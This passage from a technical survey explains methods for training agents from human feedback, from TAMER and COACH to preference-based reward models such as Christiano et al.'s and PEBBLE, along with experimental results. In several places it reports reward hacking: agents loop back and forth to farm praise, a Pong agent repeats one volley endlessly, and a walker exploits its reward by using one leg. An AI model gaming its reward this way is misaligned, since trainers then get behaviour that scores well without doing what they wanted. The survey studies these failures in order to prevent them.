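In the most informative experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs. Four maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wanted. One of these two began with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely, then raised the probability of those that fitted the trainer's responses. People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to enter the house. The others tended to walk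 back and forth collecting praise.

The reward-maximising programs could learn the task, and all six did when simulated teachers rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes. The human trainers did not switch to this strategy, and they gave the programs that planned ahead slightly more reward for intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues found the same broad pattern when the programs made no random moves and when the learners appeared as children instead of dogs.

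This is slightly at odds with the grid world result, where trainers of far-sighted agents did use more punishment. Some of the extra punishment may reflect worse behaviour, since an agent walking in circles gives its trainer more to punish. In both studies, many people failed to remove the loops even while watching an agent exploit them. It therefore seems safer to build a learner that can interpret ordinary feedback than to rely on trainers to calculate their rewards.

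### Combining the trainer with the task's own reward

If a task already has a reward, a trainer's signals can speed up learning, but they should not change which behaviour is best. FRESH adds the signals directly to the reward, which does not guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. People mark actions and states in recorded games as good or bad, and neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent then receives an extra 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good. These weights stay constant throughout training.

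FRESH never subtracts reward for a bad action or state, even though most of the labels were "bad". Xiao and colleagues found that agents could get stuck in cycles early in training, so they added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed from one step to the next. With this penalty, FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched an expert in Skiing. But an agent could still avoid the penalty while stuck in a longer loop through different-looking screens.

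Eggers and colleagues checked the trainer's feedback against the task's reward. If a trainer praises too many poor moves, their version of TAMER randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive, it scored higher than ordinary TAMER but still did not get above zero in ten episodes. The check also requires a task reward that rates individual moves, and a trainer has much less to contribute when such a reward is available.

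**Turning ratings into a potential.** If the trainer rates situations instead of actions, the ratings can serve as the potential in the shaping theorem. The ratings then change the value of finishing and the value of looping for ever by the same amount, so the choice between them depends only on the task's own reward. But rating a situation is a different judgement from saying whether the last action was right. The guarantee also prevents a trainer from correcting a task reward that leaves out something they care about. Xiao and colleagues suggest converting FRESH's predictions into a potential to prevent cycles, but left this for future work.

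**Fading the trainer out.** Another option is to let human signals influence the agent strongly at first and then less and less, until only the task's reward remains. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, tested three such methods in 2013. Each keeps an influence number for every action in every state, which rises by 1 when the trainer labels that action and falls by 0.001 at every other step. The methods use this number in different ways:

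- Reward shaping adds the trainer's signal, multiplied by its influence, to the task's reward.
- Action biasing adds the same quantity to Q, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing sometimes hands the choice to the trainer's favoured action, with a probability equal to the influence number (up to 1).

All three assume that the designer can guess how long the agent will need help. For the two that add the signal to a reward or a Q-value, the designer must also know how many points a "right" is worth. These settings do not transfer well. Griffith and colleagues tuned them for Frogger, a game about crossing a road, on a 4 by 4 grid. On a 6 by 6 grid with more cars, the same settings made almost no difference to learning. Reward shaping can also make the agent loop before the influence fades. In the smaller game, where winning earned 500 points, the agent could loop endlessly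 if a label was worth more than one point.

**Policy Shaping.** Griffith and colleagues' method is Advise, the label-counting method described earlier. It treats labels as evidence about which action is best rather than as part of the reward, much as Ho's more successful learners did. Its formula comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. When C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.8, a good action is four times as likely as a bad one to be labeled "right". Each "right" label in excess of the "wrong" ones therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4, so two give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

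Labels like these can outweigh what the agent has learned from the task's reward. Suppose there are two actions, and experience gives the praised one only a 30% chance of being best. Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has just one right action, so the labels favour the praised action by 94% to 6%. Multiplying the two estimates and rescaling raises the praised action's chance of being best to 0.3 × 0.94 / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06), or about 87%.

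The agent never adds up labels along its path, so it cannot accumulate praise by going around a loop. In the earlier example, labeling each step forward "right" and each step back "wrong" would make the agent more and more likely to finish.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated teachers in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant no improvement over an agent without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best alternatives scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger but scored lower than action biasing in Pac-Man, by 0.13 to 0.25.

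Advise also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are scarce.

Cederborg and colleagues later tried the method with 26 people, setting C at 0.7. Everyone labelled moves in the same Pac-Man videos, and an agent then used each person's labels while learning over 1,000 games. A win was worth 500 points.

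| Source of labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher because it marked good alternatives to its one winning strategy as wrong. The people stayed silent on about 30% of moves. When Cederborg and colleagues told them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371. When the instructions said it would treat silence as criticism, the scores were 459 and 410.

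These tests leave out the feedback delays that TAMER was built to handle. Griffith and colleagues applied every label to the action just taken, and Cederborg's videos paused after each move to give people time to respond. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the method to larger problems with a neural network that generalises from the labels, but they also tested it only in simulation.

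A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. Many of Ho's participants, for example, would have praised a dog for every step along the path, including those away from the house. With C at 0.8, praising the same wrong move ten times would put the odds that it is right at more than a million to one.

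## Feedback that depends on the learner (the virtual dog and COACH, 2017)

TAMER and Advise both assume that an action deserves the same rating whenever the agent takes it in the same situation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption with a virtual dog. They asked people online to train it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The experimenters coded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

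The dog followed a script, so the ratings had no effect on it. Each person watched three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad (it cut straight across the green squares), passable (it avoided them by a roundabout route) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). On the third walk, every dog took the same roundabout route, and the experimenters compared people's ratings of the first step.

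| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. In earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as an agent improved, but they might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group here praised a step that the other two punished. However, the experimenters told people in advance how good their dog was, which may have made the contrast sharper than in ordinary training.

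A method that predicts feedback from the state and action alone makes only one prediction for this step, which cannot match both +9.8 and −18.3. A trainer may praise the step early on and punish it later while wanting the same thing throughout. TAMER's prediction then drifts from the first rating towards the second. Advise counts one "right" and one "wrong", which cancel and leave it with no evidence either way about the step.

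### Why the advantage changes sign

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does, so it changes as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a state has three actions with Q values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's behaviour in later states stays the same.

| The agent always picks | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
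|---|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action corresponds to the dog's roundabout route. Its advantage is +5 for a learner that always picks the worst action and −5 for one that always picks the best. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers also learn to adjust their feedback this way. Trainers praise bigger improvements more and phase out the praise as a habit forms. They also reward a rough version of a behaviour at first, then punish it once the animal can do better.

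People's ratings in the dog experiment only partly match the advantage. If people reported exact advantages, a dog that repeated its passable walk would get 0, and a dog that had got worse would get the lowest rating. Instead, people gave the repeated walk an average of −18.3, which was not significantly different from the −10.8 they gave the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were annoyed that the first dog had learned nothing from two rounds of training. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that the feedback is the advantage.

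### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on the advantage interpretation, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It starts from the policy gradient, which shows how to change the policy's parameters, θ, to increase its expected return. The gradient is

Σ over states of d(s) × Σ over actions of ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a there, and ∇ means the slope with respect to θ.

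The agent can't try every action at every step, but its own experience already samples states and actions in the right proportions. Common actions turn up more often, so the learner divides by π(s, a) to compensate. The update after one action is then

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and f is an estimate of how good the action was. The fraction is the slope of the log-probability, which served the same purpose in the key task.

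In an ordinary actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and a learned estimate of V is the critic. The method uses the critic to compute f, which is the one-step estimate of the advantage described earlier. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's rating as f.

This update is unbiased if the trainer's average rating satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v can be any function of the state that does not depend on the action. It drops out because the probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. A trainer can therefore report Q (with v = 0) or the advantage (with v = V). In either case COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

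The condition also allows some excess praise. Suppose a trainer in the key task adds 3 to every advantage, giving +8 for taking the key and −2 for skipping it. At even odds, the two shifts are 8 × 1/2 = 4 and −2 × −1/2 = 1, which average 2.5, the same as with accurate ratings. But extra praise for only some actions would bias the update.

A trainer also has to judge the agent's current policy. They can't see its action probabilities, so they have to estimate them by watching the agent. A button that records only approval or disapproval gives the direction of the update but little information about its size.

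### Traces and delays

COACH handles late feedback in two ways. It assumes a fixed delay of d steps, so a rating applies first to the action taken d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade. At each step, the learner updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇π / π for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

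The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit for older actions fades. At 0.95, the action d steps ago gets full credit, the one before it gets 95% as much, and the one ten steps before it gets about 60%. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

The trace lets a trainer reward a whole sequence, but it also credits each action with the sum of the ratings that follow, with λ acting like a discount factor. A constant bonus no longer cancels if some actions make the episode last longer, because those actions are credited with more of it. A long trace can therefore bring back the loops that trap reward-maximising agents.

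### From a grid to a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in an 8 by 5 grid, using three types of simulated trainer. Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for:

- Q-learning did best when the trainer gave only the task's rewards. COACH did badly with λ at 0 but reached reasonable behaviour with λ at 0.9.
- TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the trainer marked each action against a fixed ideal policy. Q-learning did badly because it went round in loops to collect praise.
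- COACH did best when the trainer reported the current advantage. TAMER failed to reach the goal in any of 100 episodes in 29% of its runs.

They then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send ratings of −1, +1 or +4. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ratings of −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken two minutes earlier would still get about 70% of full credit.

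COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a pink ball, but failed at the two that built on earlier training. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a single +4. After this training, the robot using COACH went to the cylinder without the ball, but TAMER failed because it could not assign credit over such a long sequence.

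TAMER also tended to forget, and the researchers built a scenario that reliably caused this. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

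The praise had stopped the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Suppose TAMER predicts a signal of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for staying, the model lowers its prediction for staying because 1 is less than 5. If the prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward. With COACH, any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely.

The only trainer in these trials was a co-author, who deliberately and gradually reduced praise as the robot improved. The trials show what COACH can do with feedback that suits it, but they don't show how well it would work with an ordinary user.

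*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extends the method to neural networks that learn from images. The agent, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in the video game Minecraft. Learning each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The trainers were again two of the researchers, and they gave less feedback as the agent improved. The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. Deep COACH avoids this by keeping the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few ratings can change which action is most likely.

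It also stores short stretches of behaviour, each ending in a rating, and learns from them repeatedly. It reweights old actions according to how likely the current policy is to take them, but it doesn't update the ratings, even though the method assumes that feedback depends on the current policy. In the three-action example, once the agent had learned the best action, a new rating for the middle action would be −5, but the stored +5 would still count as praise.

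### What happens when the trainer reports something else

COACH's guarantee covers trainers who report Q or the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) object that a real trainer may instead give step-by-step rewards or mark actions as right or wrong. They claim that COACH can end with a poor policy whether the feedback is rewards, right-or-wrong marks or advantages, because it ignores the task's discount factor.

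In their example, an agent that goes left collects 4 and then 10, while one that goes right collects 10 and then nothing. Left is better only if gamma is above 0.6. At 0.5, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10. If COACH receives these rewards as feedback and its trace does not fade, it adds them without discounting, gets 14 for left and 10 for right, and goes left.

Shah and colleagues' fix, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies the feedback at step t of an episode by gamma^t. It clears the trace at the start of each episode, without decaying it during the episode. With a gamma of 0.5, the E-COACH agent correctly goes right. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges for all three types of feedback. With accurate advantages, the longer trace adds no bias because later advantages average 0 whatever the agent does now.

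The objection is weaker than it first appears. Although the abstract includes advantage feedback in the objection, Shah and colleagues later accept that the original COACH should converge with advantage feedback. In the left-or-right example, setting λ to 0.5 would also give the correct choice. However, λ cannot make early steps count for more than late ones, which matters when the same parameters control behaviour in several states.

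The repair also has problems. At a gamma of 0.9, feedback on the fiftieth step has only about 0.5% of the weight of feedback on the first. The proof for right-or-wrong marks also assumes that the agent can keep earning marks forever, so positive circuits can return in a task that ends at a goal. For example, if a right move earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then when gamma exceeds about 0.62, stepping away from the goal and back forever is worth more than finishing. In a simulated grid, E-COACH learned well from all three types of feedback, but Shah and colleagues did not run the original COACH for comparison.

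### Scales, drift and mistakes

A slider can show how much better an action was, which a yes-or-no button can't, but people may not use the scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, had 90 people rate 100 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the people rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone then rated the same 100 clips again without being told they were repeats.

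| Type of rating | Clips given a matching rating both times | Matches expected from random ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The random figures assume that a rater picks every option equally often. The finer scale does well against that baseline. It also took almost no extra time, with each group needing about 30 minutes in total. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two types of rating tracked Q, the advantage or the ranking of actions.

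People's standards still drifted between the two rounds. Of the 90 people, 74 noticeably shifted their average rating, most of them upwards, even though the robot's policy, and therefore its true advantages, had not changed. People on the 0-to-10 scale also used it very differently from one another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports similar differences in a study of eight people, who varied even in how many rating levels they used.

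Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that sorts each person's 0-to-10 scores into a positive and a negative group and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. In a task with a maximum of 14 points, TAMER agents trained on the filtered scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on good-or-bad ratings. Agents trained on the unfiltered scores did slightly worse than those trained on good-or-bad ratings.

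Random mistakes matter less when feedback is plentiful. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, flipped a simulated teacher's ratings at random and found that Deep COACH could still learn a pole-balancing task with 40% of them wrong. When they limited the number of ratings, the agent improved at first and then got worse. They recovered much of the lost performance by adding a second network that detects ratings that are probably wrong and reverses them, though it needed a few dozen correct ratings to start with.

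For comparison, if the good-or-bad raters in Yu's study made independent mistakes at a constant rate, their 76.3% self-agreement would imply that about 14% of their ratings were wrong. That is well below 40%, but a mistake that a rater makes both times counts as agreement.

Drift may need a different remedy, because a change in a trainer's ratings can reflect the agent's progress as well as the trainer's mood. *Pref-GUIDE* used ratings from 50 people and found that nearly identical behaviour often got very different scores at different times. It attributes this to people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal, much as the dog's trainers did. It compares moments within a five-second window and counts rating differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties.

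With feedback from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons beat agents trained on the raw ratings in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game. Taking a vote among the 50 separately trained reward models on each comparison worked best, and it beat expert-designed rewards in two games.

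## Choosing between short clips (Atari games and simulated robots, 2017)

A TAMER or COACH trainer has to watch the agent for as long as it learns. That is practical for fifteen minutes of Bowling, but many agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgements. This model then supplied a reward for every step, including the 99% or more that nobody had watched.

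Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two clips instead of rating each one. Choosing doesn't require a fixed standard, so it is less affected when a rater's standards drift. They found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially in the robot tasks.

### From two clips to a reward

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
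2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person marks one as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers, leaving out every "can't tell".

The instructions told people to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. An agent with more lives left, or on a later level, deserved no extra credit. Christiano and colleagues were therefore asking about the reward collected inside the clip, not the value of the agent's position. (Whether people really judge clips this way is a matter of dispute, which the delivery-van study takes up.)

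To connect the answers with rewards, let R1 and R2 be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The Elo ratings of chess players work similarly. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training reduces the total penalty.

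The formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is much better. If someone hits the wrong key on a pair with a predicted difference of 10, the penalty is 10, about as much as the total for fourteen pairs on which the model predicted 50/50. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, so the penalty for a single answer never exceeds about 3. Like the parameter C in Advise, this allows only for random mistakes.

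"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the human comparisons, and averaged their predictions after putting them on a common scale. It also shifted the rewards to average 0, because comparisons cannot determine their overall level. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change which clip the model predicts people will prefer.

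That level would matter if the agent could end its own episode, since an agent that gets a high reward for every step can collect more reward by stalling than by finishing. Christiano and colleagues had removed such endings for another reason. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without human feedback.

### Credit inside a clip

In the robot tasks, each answer covered clips of 15 to 60 steps, but the reward model had to give every step its own number. To see how this is possible, suppose that clips last two steps and that a walking robot can only stride, wobble or fall.

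| Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Stride and wobble is better than fall and wobble | A stride is worth more than a fall |
| Wobble and stride is better than fall and stride | A wobble is worth more than a fall |
| Stride and fall ties with wobble and wobble | A wobble is worth the average of a stride and a fall |

In the first two comparisons, the shared step adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. Rewards of 1 for a stride, 0 for a wobble and −1 for a fall fit all three answers. Rewards of 10, 0 and −10 would fit them too, but in the formula the scale depends on how often people disagree. If they choose a stride over a wobble 73% of the time, the two rewards differ by 1.

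The reward model learns these numbers through small corrections. Each answer raises the prediction for every step of the preferred clip and lowers the prediction for every step of the other clip by the same amount. If the first answer prefers a stride and a wobble to two falls, the wobble gets as much credit as the stride. Later pairs can correct this, but only if some of them contain a stride without a wobble, or a wobble without a stride. TAMER's time window has the same limitation. Real robots never repeat a step exactly, so the method relies on the network giving similar steps similar rewards.

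A comparison also covers only what happens within the clips, so someone who sees a second and a half of a game can't credit a move made ten seconds earlier. The reinforcement learning algorithm still has to assign that credit, by adding up the predicted rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots.

### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's reward from the agent and used it to measure performance. They also ran tests with a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

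With 700 labels, agents performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient as simulated ones, except on Ant, a walking robot, where they did much better. The instructions for Ant told people to judge first whether the robot was upright, then how fast it moved. The task's own reward included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less, so some of the human labels' advantage came from the instructions.

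The Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. In the racing game Enduro, they played better than the standard algorithm trained on the game's score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so that algorithm seldom found any reward, whereas people gave credit for progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level. Agents trained on simulated labels eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the problem was probably the human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences are hard to interpret.

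The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

Robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the simulated rater judged by the true reward alone. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also rewards behaviour that high reward typically follows.

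Suppose a robot must lean forward before it can speed up, and only speed earns reward. Clips that show leaning often show the speed that follows, so people tend to prefer them, and the learner credits every step in them. The agent then earns reward as soon as it leans. This brings reward forward, as potential-based shaping does, but without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so the robot might learn to lean and never run. Christiano and colleagues also mention other explanations, such as a change in the scale of the rewards, and their experiments don't show which is correct.

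The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. In an Atari run of 50 million steps, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover only about 0.55% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

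Shorter clips would not have saved much time, because people needed a moment to understand even a short clip. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

People also had to keep labeling clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the reward model was not trained on the situations the agent reached as it improved. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley endlessly.

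### Choosing which clips to show

Most comparisons between clips improve the reward model little, because it can already predict which clip a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions of three reward models differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Later tests gave the idea more support. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of choosing pairs for a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain answers worked best, whether the measure of uncertainty was disagreement between reward models or how close one model's prediction was to 50%. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than choosing at random. The gains may depend on the task being hard, since the related study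 *PEBBLE* found none on two simpler robots.

Uncertain pairs are often close calls, and the simulated rater in B-Pref rated more of them as ties. People may find close calls slow and unpleasant to judge, even though a program can judge them instantly. Some recent methods therefore choose pairs that people can judge easily. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with obvious movement in different directions, and it beat five earlier methods on six simulated and four real robot tasks. In a user study of *CRED* (2026) with six questions per task, participants rated its comparisons 6 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5 for two alternatives.

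### Reusing old experience

The 2017 method also wasted experience, because its reinforcement learning algorithms learned only from recent behaviour. This was partly because the reward model kept changing and old rewards went out of date. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stored everything the agent had done and recalculated all the rewards whenever the reward model changed. Deep COACH could not do this with its stored ratings, because it had no model of how the trainer would rate the same action now.

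PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback. A new agent moves at random, so early clips show little worth comparing. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state).

The first clips then show a variety of behaviour, which gives the rater something to choose between.

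PEBBLE, trained with 1,400 simulated labels, matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and gave it more labels, but it still did not match that newer algorithm trained on the true reward. A member of the research team used PEBBLE to teach Hopper a backflip from 50 comparisons, where the 2017 method had used 900. This is a large reduction, but it comes from comparing two demonstrations rather than controlled trials.

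Human labels can be useful even when a reward already exists. A simulated walker trained on its standard reward got top scores while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

Training robot arms takes far more feedback. The B-Pref experiments allowed PEBBLE 10,000 or 20,000 labels for tasks such as pressing a button. At four seconds each, 20,000 comparisons would take a person about 22 hours, so the claim of diminishing returns does not apply to these tasks.

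### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Because so many labels are expensive, most researchers test their methods with simulated raters. Until 2021 these raters were usually perfect. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to supply less reliable ones, each with a single flaw or habit:

- One chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry formula.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
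- One skips pairs in which neither clip contains much reward.
- One declares a tie when the clips are nearly equal.
- One is short-sighted and multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step then has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Wrong answers did the most damage. Both PEBBLE and the 2017 method often did badly with the rater that made 10% mistakes and with the one that chose at random by the formula. Softening the labels to allow for 10% random answers, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped. Ties and skipped pairs did no harm and sometimes helped. On the four-legged robot, raters that declared ties or skipped pairs led to better results than one that always picked the correct winner. Forcing a rater to choose between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists.

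These flaws are all still simple, and the mistakes are independent of one another. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared human answers with those of a perfect simulated rater and found that they often disagreed. In a maze task, for example, people noticed which way the robot was heading, while the simulated rater counted only the reward inside the clip. Several methods did well with simulated labels but much worse with human ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that tests with simulated labels can mislead.

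### Letting some steps count more

The Bradley-Terry sum gives every step of a clip equal weight. A person may decide on the strength of one moment, such as a fall, and may judge that moment in the light of what came before. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of rewards with

w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + … + wH × rH,

where H is the number of steps in the clip. The reward r for a step depends on everything up to that step, and the weight w depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learns both from the same comparisons. Nobody tells it which moments mattered. In clips from the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

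With human labels, this approach helped most in the mazes:

| Average score | Maze navigation | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 labels per task and did the labeling themselves. Most sets took at most ten minutes to label, and the longest took one to two hours. Their method performs better than the standard reward model with the same labels, but they do not report how many more labels the standard model would need to match it. They also taught Hopper to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons. The standard model failed at this because it cannot count rotations from the current state alone.

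The weights help explain the comparisons, but during training the agent receives only the reward r for each step. Suppose two steps both have a reward of 2, but one has a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.1. The agent earns 2 for each, even though the first contributed five times as much to the person's choice. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, changed the rewards themselves. They trained a second network, a world model, to predict what happens next in the task. This network gives each earlier step an attention weight, which measures how much the prediction relies on that step. They assumed that the steps most useful for predicting the future are the ones people notice. If a clip has a total predicted reward of 10 and three steps with attention weights of 0.6,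 0.3 and 0.1, the method pulls their rewards towards 6, 3 and 1. The reward model is still trained to fit people's comparisons.

In robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded at least 80% of the time with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed. It also recovered 20% more reward on average in these tasks, and 15% more in walking and similar tasks. In one task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with no wrong labels. Spreading the reward evenly over each clip gave results close to PEBBLE's, so it seems to matter which steps get the reward.

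However, a simulated rater produced all of these labels, and it weighed every step's reward equally, so it had no pattern of attention for the weights to imitate. The results show that the weights make reward learning easier, but not that they match what people look at. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may care about different moments.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that the underlying problem remains. A comparison constrains only the total for each clip, so a total of 5 over five steps could mean 1 for each step or 5 for a single one. Most methods nevertheless train the policy on these uncertain step values. PAWS uses only the total. It learns an advantage, A, for each clip and trains the policy to imitate stored clips, giving every action in a clip the same weight,

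exp(A / λ),

where a smaller λ concentrates the imitation on the best clips. This avoids false precision, but useless actions in a good clip get as much credit as useful ones, and only the variety of the data can separate them. In simulated robot tasks with simulated labels, PAWS consistently beat the methods that score individual steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite course and adds a few expert demonstrations to help find the important steps.

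### Robot control in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work reduces the need for human labels by getting information from other sources. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a reward based on prior knowledge of the task and uses human feedback to learn only a correction. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that relates images to text to compare most of the clips. A more reliable rater judges only the pairs on which that model has low confidence, and these judgments are also used to improve the model. This reduced the number of questions to the reliable rater by up to 80%, and by up to 90% in total when the improved model was reused on other tasks.

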